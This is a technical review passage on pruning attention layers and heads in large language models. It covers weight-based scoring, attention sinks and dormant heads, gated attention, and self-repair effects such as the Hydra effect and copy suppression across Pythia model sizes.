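### Scoring from weights and replacing layers

The cosine score requires running sample text through the model. *GatePrune* instead looks for suppressed attention layers using only the weights, by measuring the coupling between their query and key matrices. In each head, the product $W_q^h (W_k^h)^{\top}$ determines how strongly the content of one token can direct attention to another. If this product is close to zero, every comparison between tokens is also close to zero, and the softmax gives all available tokens about the same weight, so the head just averages over the text.

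This makes weak coupling a reasonable sign that a layer does little, and it doesn't depend on the choice of sample text. But a uniform average could still be large or useful, for example by carrying information about the general topic of a text. Some heads also attend very selectively to a token whose value vector is almost zero, so they add little even though their query and key weights look strong. This can be detected only from their outputs, which depend on the text.

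A method called Neural Block Linearization keeps a cheap substitute in place of the attention layer. It replaces the layer with a linear map fitted to the layer's inputs and outputs. If $x$ is the input for a token and $a$ the output of the attention layer, the least-squares fit chooses a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a - (Wx + b)\rVert^2$$

Removing the layer is equivalent to setting both $W$ and $b$ to zero, so the fitted linear map cannot have a larger squared error than removal on the data used to fit it. The constant $b$ also preserves the layer's average output, as mean-ablation does for single heads.

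A linear map applied to each token separately cannot move information between tokens, and it needs no keys or values. If a model works well when such a map replaces an attention layer but badly when the layer is simply removed, the layer was useful mostly for a computation that did not require attention. A researcher who only removed the layer would conclude that it was necessary, but would learn little about whether the model needs its heads to move information between tokens.

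### What short multiple-choice tests miss

He and colleagues also tested a long-text version of Llama-2-7B on prompts of 2,000 to 14,000 tokens. The model had to sort messages from bank customers into 77 categories, given one to five solved examples of each category. Average accuracy was 65.6% for the intact model, 65.4% without two attention layers, 61.4% without four, and 48.0% without eight. On the short tests, removing eight of 32 attention layers had lowered Mistral-7B's score by half a point. There were only 100 messages at each length, but a loss of almost 18 points is too large to be chance. He and colleagues conclude that the pruned model maintains its performance on this task, but this is true only when two layers are removed. Removing eight feed-forward layers instead lowered accuracy further, to 39.0%.

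Removing attention layers can do even more damage in models that search for documents instead of generating text. In *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers* (2025), removing 16 attention layers reduced the scores of one such model to nearly zero on several datasets.

Multiple-choice accuracy can also stay nearly the same while a model gets much worse at predicting or summarising text. Men and colleagues removed nine of the 32 blocks from a compressed version of Llama-2-7B. Accuracy on MMLU was 43.2% before and 43.4% after, but perplexity rose from 8 to 41. In the uncompressed model, a similar cut lowered MMLU accuracy only from 45.4% to 44.0%, while the score for summarising news articles fell from 19.4 to 0.7. These cuts removed feed-forward layers as well as attention, so removing attention alone would probably do less damage.

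Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, looked for hidden damage from removing only attention layers. They removed up to 16 layers from Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B, and the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen-3. They used He and colleagues' score and tested the models on eight datasets. Besides accuracy, they measured whether standard methods could still identify the words an answer depended on, and whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

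The methods, LIME and Kernel SHAP, alter the input and use the changes in the model's output to estimate the importance of each token. If the estimates are right, deleting the most important tokens should make the model much less confident in its answer. Tropeano and colleagues deleted the top 10% to 50% of tokens and averaged the loss of confidence, a measure called comprehensiveness. Higher values suggest that the explanation is faithful to the model. On the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, the results with LIME were as follows:

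| Model | Accuracy with 0, 8 and 12 layers removed | Comprehensiveness with 0, 8 and 12 layers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 77.7, 76.5, 74.7 | 0.28, 0.11, 0.08 |
| Llama-3 8B | 82.1, 82.3, 80.0 | 0.38, 0.34, 0.33 |
| Mistral 7B | 83.6, 83.0, 77.2 | 0.34, 0.32, 0.20 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 85.1, 79.9, 62.8 | 0.48, 0.42, 0.22 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 86.6, 85.7, 81.1 | 0.60, 0.55, 0.41 |

Removing eight attention layers from Llama-2 lowers its accuracy by only 1.2 points but cuts its comprehensiveness by more than half. The other models change less with eight layers removed, and on some other datasets comprehensiveness hardly changes or even rises. It can also change erratically. On BoolQ, removing one layer from Llama-3 lowered comprehensiveness from 0.38 to 0.09, but with four layers removed it was 0.34, while accuracy stayed at 82%. Tropeano and colleagues point out that the measure depends on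 the model's confidence. If pruning lowers that confidence, it has less room to fall, so a lower comprehensiveness value doesn't necessarily mean that the explanation is worse.

To compare confidence with accuracy, they sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence and computed the expected calibration error:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{l=1}^{10} \frac{|B_l|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_l) - \mathrm{conf}(B_l)\bigr|$$

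Here $B_l$ is the set of answers in bin $l$, $n$ is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the average accuracy and confidence in the bin. A model that is 90% confident in 100 answers and gets 70 of them right has an error of 0.2. The error tended to grow for Mistral and Llama as more attention layers were removed, and it did not reliably follow accuracy. For Qwen it shrank on the three sentiment datasets. Confidence and accuracy may have fallen together there, so the smaller error is not necessarily an improvement.

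Accuracy was erratic on these three datasets. Removing one attention layer raised Llama-2's accuracy on one set of film reviews from 62% to 78%. On another set, it scored 49%, no better than guessing, both before and after the removal of 16 layers.

### Why a removable layer may contain useful heads

An attention layer can be removable even when none of its heads is idle, because the layer adds the sum of its heads' outputs to the residual stream, and that sum can be small when its terms are large. Suppose one head adds a vector $v$ and another head in the same layer adds $-v$. Together they leave the stream unchanged, so the layer gets a score of zero and removing it has no effect. But removing only one of the two heads would leave the other's vector in the stream and might do considerable harm.

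The score is also an average over many tokens. If a head changes the stream strongly on one token in a hundred, with a score of 0.3 there, and the layer does nothing on the other tokens, the layer's average score is only 0.003. This is lower than the score of a layer that makes slight, useless changes everywhere. Heads may also affect the model's confidence more than its choice of answer, which Tropeano and colleagues suggest could explain why calibration changes while accuracy does not. Because of self-repair, the intact model may also use a layer that it can do without.

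Even if most heads in a layer are redundant, a single important head can be enough that removing the layer greatly reduces accuracy. Removing only whole layers therefore misses the redundant heads in such a layer. This makes the result for Llama-2-70B a lower bound on the share of heads that can be removed, since removing heads one by one might allow a larger share to be removed for the same loss of accuracy.

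## Heads that attend to a sink token and add almost nothing

Many heads add almost nothing on their own. Such a head directs most of its attention to an attention sink, a token that receives a lot of attention despite carrying little relevant information. The sink is usually the first token, which in many models is a start-of-text marker. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, the head's output is too, and researchers call the head dormant on that input. Removing a whole attention layer can be harmless even when its heads are active, because their outputs may cancel.

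*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, gives the usual explanation for sinks. The softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to one, so the head must assign weight even when no token is relevant. Weight on a token with a value vector near zero does the least harm because it adds almost nothing to the head's output.

### How the output becomes almost zero

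Take an invented head with value vectors of only two numbers, and a text of three tokens that begins with a start marker. The third token's query gives these comparisons and weights:

| | Start marker | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison (before the softmax) | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Attention weight | 0.987 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Value vector | (0.01, 0) | (2, 1) | (1, −2) |

The head's output for the third token is the weighted average of the value vectors, about (0.030, −0.007). Its length is 0.03, while the two ordinary value vectors each have length 2.24. Setting this output to zero changes the residual stream very little.

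Suppose the second token is one the head responds to, so that its comparison is 9 instead of 1. It receives 95% of the weight, and the output is about (1.91, 0.95), which is 70 times as long as before. Only the text differs between the two cases, since the head's weight matrices are the same.

The example also shows why the start marker is useful. Without it, and with both comparisons at 1, the two remaining tokens would each receive half of the weight, and the head would output (1.5, −0.5), an average of two tokens unrelated to its function.

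Real models have the same arrangement. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that in Llama-3-8B, the first token of a text has much shorter value vectors than other tokens have on average. Its keys are also short, which alone would make their dot products with queries small. But they point in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries, which more than makes up for their length.

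Sinks do not depend on meaningful text. Gu and colleagues found that 99% of heads in Llama-3-8B gave the first token an average attention weight above 0.3 on natural text, and 91% did so on random tokens. The share fell to zero when the text was a single repeated token, because every token then has the same residual stream as the first.

They also trained small models with about 60 million parameters and found that sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of a 20,000-step run. Models trained on too little data did not develop them. Sinks therefore develop during training, unlike the low cosine scores of attention layers, which He and colleagues also found in untrained models.

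### A head that is dormant on prose and active on code

Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, studied how a head becomes dormant by training a transformer with one attention head and one feed-forward layer on artificial text. Most characters were chosen with fixed probabilities that depended only on the previous character, a rule that a feed-forward layer can learn without attention. But after a "t", an "e" or a space, the next character copied the one just before that trigger, so the model needed attention to retrieve it.

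The trained head attended to the preceding character at the triggers and to the start marker everywhere else. Zeroing the head's output made the model worse than random guessing at the copying task but did not affect its other predictions. The head was necessary for copying even though it was dormant on most tokens.

Guo and colleagues explain the sink by two changes that reinforce each other during training. When the model can already predict the next character without the head, adding an ordinary token's value vector makes the prediction worse, so training shifts attention weight to the start marker. As the start marker gets more weight, its own value vector worsens the prediction more, so training shrinks that vector, which in turn favors shifting even more weight to the start marker.

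In a simplified version of the model, they prove how fast the first change happens. Let $\alpha$ be the comparison with the start marker and $t$ the training time. The more weight the marker already has, the less a further increase in $\alpha$ improves the prediction, and for large $\alpha$

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} \propto e^{-2\alpha}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\log t$$

The sink thus keeps growing, but more and more slowly, after the predictions have stopped improving noticeably. Under the same theory, a head can also add almost nothing without a strong sink if the start marker's value vector cancels those of the other tokens. In the experiments, though, training always tended towards strong sinks.

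Guo and colleagues tested whether large models develop in the same way, using published checkpoints of OLMo-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. In one of its later layers, the average attention weight on the sinks rose to more than 90% early in training and stayed there, while the sinks' value vectors shrank. This fits the theory, but the measurements come from a single prompt of two short sentences.

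The best-known example from Guo and colleagues is head 25 of layer 16 in Llama-2-7B, counting both from zero. It attends to the sink on Wikipedia articles and to other tokens on code from GitHub. Zeroing its output greatly increased the model's loss on code but hardly changed it on Wikipedia text. They picked this head because its behaviour was easy to interpret. They report that many other heads also change with the context, but do not estimate how many.

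A head that is idle on one test set may therefore be necessary on another. Ranking the heads of Llama-2-7B on encyclopedia articles would place this head among the first to remove, and testing the pruned model on encyclopedic facts would not reveal the mistake. Some of the heads that could be removed from OPT-66B may also be needed for code, since none of the 14 tests used on that model involved code.

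### What sinks do for the model

Heads can also switch between the two states from one token to the next. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start marker. In the paper's example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start marker has the shortest, so the head makes a large change when the previous token is an apostrophe and almost none otherwise.

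Barbero and colleagues argue that large models need such a default. Every active head mixes information from different tokens, and after many layers the tokens' vectors may become too similar to be useful. To measure the mixing, they changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect on the other tokens. The change spread much further when they left out the start marker.

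Their theory gives an upper limit on how strongly one token can affect another. The limit sums the products of the attention weights along all paths between the two tokens, so it grows with the number of layers and heads and the length of the text. They therefore expected stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. To test the effect of length, they trained models with 120 million parameters that differed only in how much text they could process at once. Sinks were almost absent at 128 tokens and much more common at longer lengths, although all the models reached a similar loss.

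Dormant heads can be removed even if the sink token they attend to is useful, because their output is already near zero. Removing the sink token itself can do much more harm. In a small model that had always seen the start marker during training, leaving the marker out raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, because all the heads that had relied on it now had to average over other tokens.

For size, Barbero and colleagues compared three Llama 3.1 models. They counted the heads with an average weight of at least 0.8 on the first token over 170 prompts. The last column follows from their figures:

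| Model | Heads | Share with a strong sink | Number of other heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 46.0% | about 550 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 73.5% | about 1,360 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,128 | 78.3% | about 3,500 |

The largest model has almost 16 times as many heads as the smallest, but only about six times as many heads without a strong sink. If every head with a strong sink could be pruned, the prunable fraction would rise steeply with model size.

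The trend in sinks may not be general. Gu and colleagues compared sizes in five families of models, including GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, and found that sinks became more common with size only in Pythia, a family the research group EleutherAI built for such comparisons. Even the smallest Pythia model, with 14 million parameters, has sinks. The two results may be compatible, because Gu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.3. Nearly all the heads of Llama-3-8B pass that threshold, so the share can rise little in larger models, but a threshold of 0.8 can still show differences between them.

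The second reason is that an average weight of 0.8 on the sink does not make a head useless. A head like the one for apostrophes can attend to the sink on nine tokens out of ten and still be necessary for the tenth. Finding out how many heads can be removed requires removing them and testing the model.

### Measuring the output instead of the attention

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues did this for 14 models. They compared 12 scores for detecting inactive heads, which come from six measurements:

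- the average attention to the first token
- how concentrated the attention is on a few tokens
- the length of the first token's value vector
- the average length of all value vectors
- the length of the head's output for the last token
- the average length of its output over all tokens

Each measurement gives two scores, the plain number and the number divided by its average over the heads in the same layer. For the output over all $n$ tokens of a text, the second version is

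$$r^h = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\lVert A_i^h\rVert}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{j=1}^{H}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\lVert A_i^j\rVert}$$

where $A_i^h$ is the output of head $h$ for token $i$. With a threshold of 0.1, for example, a head counts as inactive if its outputs are less than a tenth as long as the layer's average.

Choosing heads by attention to the first token allowed only 4.6% to be zeroed on average within the 1% limit on MMLU, compared with 12% for the best of the other scores. The 12% is slightly inflated because the best score was picked after the results were seen, but relative output length was the best of the 12 scores for eight models and among the best three for 13.

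Output length is a better measure than attention to the first token because it depends on both the weights and the values. A head may give 80% of its weight to a sink and the rest to a token with a long value vector. In the three-token example, its output would have a length of about 0.45, 15 times that of the dormant head. A test based on attention to the first token would wrongly mark this head as inactive.

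Measuring attention to the first token also misses some inactive heads, because the sink is not always the first token. Qwen2.5-7B tends to use the second, and OLMo-2-7B divides the attention between two tokens. In the instruction-tuned version of OLMo-2-7B, attention to the first token identified only 1.5% of the heads as removable, while the best other score identified 19.5%. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had to lower the threshold for attention to the first token to 0.077 to mark 15% of this model's heads as inactive on MMLU, and that is hardly enough attention to call the token a sink.

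On two other tests, PIQA and WinoGrande, the corresponding thresholds were 0.265 and 0.109, and the heads that passed them were in quite different layers. The thresholds for relative output length stayed between 0.435 and 0.473 on all three tests. Each layer's share of inactive heads was also similar from test to test, though the individual heads may have differed. All three tests use multiple-choice questions in English, so the result does not conflict with Guo and colleagues' finding about code.

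Measuring a head's relative output length requires computing its output first, so the measure is little help in speeding up a model. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also did not test how well models generate longer texts, where wrongly zeroing one head can spoil everything that follows.

### Inactive heads in five sizes of Qwen2.5

The 14 models include five sizes of Qwen2.5, a family from Alibaba. These are the largest shares of heads that could be zeroed within the 1% limit, using whichever score did best for each model and test:

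| Model | MMLU | PIQA | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.4% | 18.4% | 11.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.6% | 24.3% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.8% | 21.4% | 10.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.5% | 28.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.0% | 26.1% | 10.8% |

On MMLU, the smallest model has the largest share of removable heads. On PIQA, which asks about everyday physical tasks, the two largest models have the largest shares, and WinoGrande shows no clear pattern. The series thus gives no evidence that the share rises steadily with model size across tests.

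Small differences in this table mean little because Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tried only seven thresholds for each score, each marking about five percentage points more of the heads than the last. Models of the same size can also differ as much as models of different sizes. On MMLU, OLMo-2-7B could lose 8.3% of its heads before fine-tuning, while its three fine-tuned versions could lose 19.0% to 20.6%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share fell from 17.1% to 11.0% after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning hardly changed the distributions of the scores, so most of these differences probably come from how accuracy responds to removing heads, not from how many heads are quiet.

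The four smaller Qwen2.5 models have similar distributions on most of the scores, but the 14-billion-parameter model differs from them on all except the two based on the average length of the value vectors. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn to specialise their heads differently. Part of the difference may have a simpler cause, since the 14-billion-parameter model uses the first token as its sink and the 7-billion-parameter model tends to use the second. That would affect the scores based on the first token, but it doesn't easily explain the differences in output length.

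### Removing sink heads permanently

Zeroing different heads for each question shows how many are idle at a time, but permanently shrinking a model requires a fixed list of heads to remove. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* ranks heads by their average attention to the start marker on MMLU questions given without solved examples, then removes the highest-ranked heads. It leaves the first and last blocks intact and does not retrain the model.

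The paper first removed heads one at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Removing a head with a high sink score made almost no difference to MMLU accuracy, while removing other heads had more varied and sometimes harmful effects. Most heads with high scores were in the later layers, which fits the finding that later attention layers are the easiest to remove. Llama-3.1-8B also had fairly high scores in its early layers, but removing a head there sometimes lowered accuracy.

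Removing many heads together gave mixed results. The table shows accuracy before and after pruning. The pruning ratio is 12.5% unless stated otherwise:

| Model | Eight multiple-choice tests | Mathematics problems (GSM8K) | Programming (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 64.8 → 64.1 | 39.2 → 26.3 | 34.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.9 → 64.3 | 86.1 → 31.7 | 75.0 → 54.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3 → 63.1 (at 25%) | 49.1 → 44.5 | 36.6 → 32.9 |
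| Gemma-3-12B | 71.6 → 69.4 (at 25%) | 71.5 → 66.7 | 42.7 → 40.2 |

Qwen3-4B loses less than a point on the multiple-choice tests but almost two thirds of its accuracy on the mathematics problems. This may be because heads that are dormant when the model answers a multiple-choice question become active when it writes out a calculation, or because small errors accumulate over a long answer. The results fit both explanations, but either way the removed heads were not redundant for mathematics. At a ratio of 25%, the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B also rose from 7.7 to 20.6.

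The sink score still preserved multiple-choice accuracy better than two rival methods that rank components by the size of their weights, one of which also uses the size of their inputs. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found attention to the first token a poor guide in many models, but the two results are compatible because neither rival method measures the length of a head's output. Attention to the sink may be a better criterion than weight size but a worse one than output length.

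### Models without attention sinks

If sinks form because attention weights have to add up to one, removing that constraint should prevent them. Gu and colleagues replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which gives each token a weight between zero and one regardless of the others, so a head can give every token a weight near zero. Sinks did not appear in their models, which had up to a billion parameters. In Guo and colleagues' artificial task, replacing the softmax with ReLU, which sets negative attention scores to zero, also prevented sinks.

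Another solution keeps the softmax and adds a gate after it. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) multiplies the head's output for token $i$ by numbers between zero and one that depend on that token:

$$\tilde{A}_i^h = g_i^h \odot A_i^h$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each number in the output has its own gate. In the three-token example without a start marker, the head's output was (1.5, −0.5). Gates of 0.02 would reduce it to (0.03, −0.01), about as small as the output with the sink. Models trained with these gates on 3.5 trillion tokens had no attention sink, and the gates were often close to zero.

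The gates make sinks unnecessary, but a head with closed gates adds as little as a dormant one, and ranking heads by their attention to the first token could no longer detect it. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* acknowledges this limitation for designs that give surplus attention another outlet. According to that paper, it is untested whether such models have fewer removable heads or just as many that are harder to recognise from their attention. Measuring the length of each head's output vector after the gate should still identify the heads that are idle on a given text.

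## How the rest of the model compensates for lost heads

Dormant heads can be removed with little effect because they contribute almost nothing. A head that contributes a lot can also look redundant, because other components make up for part of its loss. This is called self-repair, and the best evidence so far suggests that it weakens as models get larger. In a comparison of six models, those with up to 1.4 billion parameters made up for all the damage to a group of important heads, while the largest, with 12 billion, made up for about a third.

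### Direct and total effects

A language model gives every possible next token a score called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Raising one token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7. To compute the logit of token $y$, the model divides the final residual stream by a scale factor $\sigma$, which is proportional to the stream's length, and takes the dot product with a vector $u_y$ for that token. The stream is a sum of component outputs, so the logit is a sum too, and head $h$ contributes

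$$DE_h = \frac{(A^h W_o^h)\cdot u_y}{\sigma}$$

This is the head's direct effect. Its total effect is the change in the logit when an experimenter removes the head and lets all later layers run on the altered stream.

An early head may have almost no direct effect but a large total effect, because later heads depend on what it writes. With self-repair, the total effect is smaller than the direct effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure the gap as

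$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE_h$$

where $\Delta$ stands for the change that the ablation causes. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

The measure covers only a head's direct effect on the output. If a head normally supplies information to a later head, and a third head supplies it when the first is missing, that is also compensation. The measure does not include it because the first head had no direct effect to restore.

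### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared direct and total effects in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one attention layer's output at the last token with the same layer's output on a different prompt, and averaged the results over 15 such replacements. This method, called resample ablation, removes the relevant information but keeps the output realistic.

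McGrath and colleagues found that, on most prompts and in most layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect. In one example, they ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then raised the logit of the model's preferred answer by more than it had before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

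Late feed-forward layers normally lower the logit of the model's preferred token. They contributed to self-repair by lowering it less when an attention layer that promoted this token was missing. Suppose an attention layer adds 1 to a logit and a later feed-forward layer responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the attention layer also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. The measured self-repair is 0.7, even though no other component has taken over the lost layer's function.

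Both responses were strongest in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost logit. The feed-forward layers' share of the response was larger when the ablated layer was later, reaching nearly all of it by layer 23 of 32. The 70% figure comes from ablating whole attention layers on factual prompts, so single heads on other texts could behave differently.

It is unclear why a model would learn to survive damage that never occurs in normal use. Wang and colleagues, who had earlier found backup heads in GPT-2 small, suspected dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break a component, which would favor models that can compensate.

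### Heads that suppress the answer

Attention heads can also suppress a prediction. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examines a head that does this in GPT-2 small, head 7 of layer 10, counting both from zero. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" again because it has just occurred. The head detects this prediction, attends back to "love", and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". This behaviour accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions for ordinary web text.

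Copy-suppression heads act even when copying is correct. When GPT-2 small has to choose between two names, they partly counteract the three heads that copy the right one. When McDougall and colleagues ablated those three heads, there was less copying to suppress, so the copy-suppression heads attended less to the name. Two of them accounted for 39% of the self-repair. Much of the rest came from backup heads, which attend more to the name and copy it when the copying heads are missing.

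A suppressor looks harmful on this task, since the right name would have a higher logit without it, but it lowers the model's loss on ordinary text. A pruning method that ranks heads by how much they help on one task could therefore remove suppressors first and weaken the model's ability to compensate for other lost heads. Suppressors may also be among the heads whose removal raised LongChat-7B's accuracy, though no one seems to have checked.

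### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads instead of whole layers, and used general text instead of prompts for one task. In Pythia-1B, for example, they measured each head on a million tokens of The Pile, EleutherAI's training data for the Pythia models. They found self-repair in many later heads of models with 160 million to 7 billion parameters. On average the repair was incomplete, so removing a head still did some damage.

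Self-repair also varied greatly from token to token. For some heads, self-repair on a given token was close to zero, and for others it exceeded the direct effect, so the model did better without the head. In Pythia-410M, head 14 of layer 20 often had a substantial direct effect, but this was a poor predictor of what happened when the head was removed. If a head is half repaired on average, the model may therefore compensate fully on some tokens and hardly at all on others.

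Part of the repair came from the final normalisation, which has no attention heads or neurons to take over any work. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter. The final normalisation divides by the stream's length, so it then scales up everything that remains. If nothing else responds, and the scale factor changes from $S$ to $S'$, the change in the correct token's logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE_h$$

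Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10 and a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on it. If removing the head shortens the residual stream so that $S/S'$ is 1.02, the first term is +0.20 and the second is −0.51. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, and the difference of 0.19 counts as self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where that effect is largest. They warn against taking the number literally, because on many tokens normalisation made up for more than the whole direct effect, and they capped each token's share at 100% before averaging. The 30% could therefore partly reflect how often normalisation more than compensates.

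Zero-ablation makes repair by the final normalisation especially common. For one head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, the scale factor fell on 91% of the examined tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean-ablation and 100% with zero-ablation. Bansal and colleagues also used zero-ablation on OPT-66B, but this repair is unlikely to explain much of the model's remaining accuracy, which depends on how the answer options compare. The final normalisation multiplies all the logits by nearly the same factor, so it can restore a model's confidence without changing which token ranks first.

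Rushing and Nanda also traced some of the repair to individual neurons in the last feed-forward layer, mostly neurons that had been suppressing the correct token. When they ablated one late head in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The compensating neurons differed between texts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten compensators on more than 16% of the tokens examined. A list of backups from one kind of prompt may therefore not apply to another.

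### Equal damage in six sizes of Pythia

Comparing the amount of repair in models of different sizes requires doing the same amount of damage to each. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues do this in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* with six Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same texts in the same order. The task is again to complete a sentence by choosing the correct one of two names. The score $m$ is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other.

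They zeroed retrieval heads, which attend from the end of the sentence to the right name and copy it, starting with those that had the largest direct effects. They then divided the result into five quantities, all measured in logits:

- $D$, the direct contribution to $m$ that the damaged heads lost
- $R$, the release, or how much less the copy-suppression heads take away from $m$ than before
- $B$, the change in the direct effects of all other heads and feed-forward layers
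- $N$, the change due to the final normalisation
- $H$, the harm, or the fall in $m$ that remains at the output

These satisfy

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

The identity holds by definition because $N$ is the remainder after the other terms. It is useful for showing where the repair comes from. For example, when Gupta and colleagues removed ten retrieval heads from GPT-2 XL, the model repaired 0.97 logits, of which 0.51 came from $B$, 0.32 from $R$, and 0.14 from $N$.

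Removing ten heads from each Pythia model would not be a fair comparison, because the top ten contribute 1.3 logits in one model and 3.7 in another. Gupta and colleagues therefore estimated how each model would respond to losing heads that contributed 0.5 logits in total ($D = 0.5$). The 410-million-parameter model repaired about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost. The 12-billion-parameter model repaired only about 0.12 logits, or 24% of the loss, which left about 0.38 logits of harm.

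They then repeated the comparison with somewhat more damage. They chose the heads on one set of 1,000 prompts and measured the effects on 2,000 new ones. The share repaired is $(D-H)/D$. For the smallest model this is (0.797 + 0.067) / 0.797, or 108%, and for the largest it is (0.851 − 0.581) / 0.851, or 32%. In the table, $B$ is the sum of their separate figures for heads and feed-forward layers:

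| Model | $D$ | $R$ | $B$ | $N$ | $H$ | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.161 | 0.120 | −0.067 | 108% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.021 | 0.045 | −0.226 | 128% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.752 | 0.028 | −0.027 | 104% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.180 | 0.065 | 0.476 | 46% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.153 | 0.009 | 0.561 | 32% |
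| Pythia-12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.144 | 0.049 | 0.581 | 32% |

The three smaller models repair all of the damage, while the three larger ones repair less than half. Most of the decline happens between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, and the two largest models repair about the same share. The differences in $D$ are too small to explain this drop. But there is only one model of each size, and the error estimates cover variation between prompts, not between training runs, so another 2.8-billion-parameter model might repair more or less.

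Gupta and colleagues attribute part of the decline to the suppressors. In the 410-million-parameter model, the suppressors take away about 1.1 logits when nothing is damaged, a quarter of the final score. At 12 billion parameters they take away 0.2 logits, or about 5%, so there is much less suppression to release. They suggest that this is because smaller models overshoot. In the four smaller models, the residual stream favours the right name over the other more strongly at the halfway point than at the output, and later layers reduce the difference. In the two largest models, the difference is greatest at the output.

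This explanation is incomplete. The overshoot disappears if one compares the right name with the average of all other tokens instead of with the other name. Release was also close to zero in the models with 1 and 1.4 billion parameters, yet these models repaired all the damage. Other attention heads did nearly all the repair in them, and in the 1-billion-parameter model a single head supplied at least 90% of the positive response.

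### Larger models still respond to the damage

Heads can respond substantially to the loss of others even in the larger models, where $B$ is low. Gupta and colleagues tested this by holding the main responding heads at their outputs from the undamaged model, so that they could not react. At 12 billion parameters, this raised the harm by about 0.30 logits, from 0.581 to 0.878, although the net response of the attention heads had been only 0.07. When they also held the suppressors fixed, the harm rose to 1.018 logits, more than the 0.851 that the removed heads had contributed.

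The largest model therefore still has heads that protect the answer. Other components may respond in ways that make the answer worse, partly cancelling the benefit of these heads. Gupta and colleagues mention this possibility but do not test whether it explains the trend with size.

In the 1-billion-parameter model, holding the one main backup head fixed added only 0.10 logits of harm, and the score stayed above its original value. Holding the suppressors fixed too raised the harm to 0.815, slightly more than $D$. The suppressors seem to compensate when the backup head cannot, so removing either kind of head alone would understate the repair's importance.

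### Other models and other kinds of damage

Gupta and colleagues also tested four OPT models with 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. At $D = 0.5$, release offset less of the loss in the larger models and none of it in the largest. This check covers only $D - R$. To measure the final harm in OPT, they instead damaged the retrieval heads by rounding their weights to 4 bits (quantization). The share of $D$ that remained as harm rose from 41% in the smallest OPT model to 98% in the largest. In Pythia it rose from 55% to 91%, though it fell between some sizes.

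The trend largely disappears when heads are removed at random. In another test, they zeroed half the heads in each Pythia model. For the random combinations that happened to include the most retrieval heads, repair was positive and shrank with model size. For ordinary random combinations, repair varied around zero with no steady trend. This makes sense because removing half the heads at random also removes many that could have compensated.

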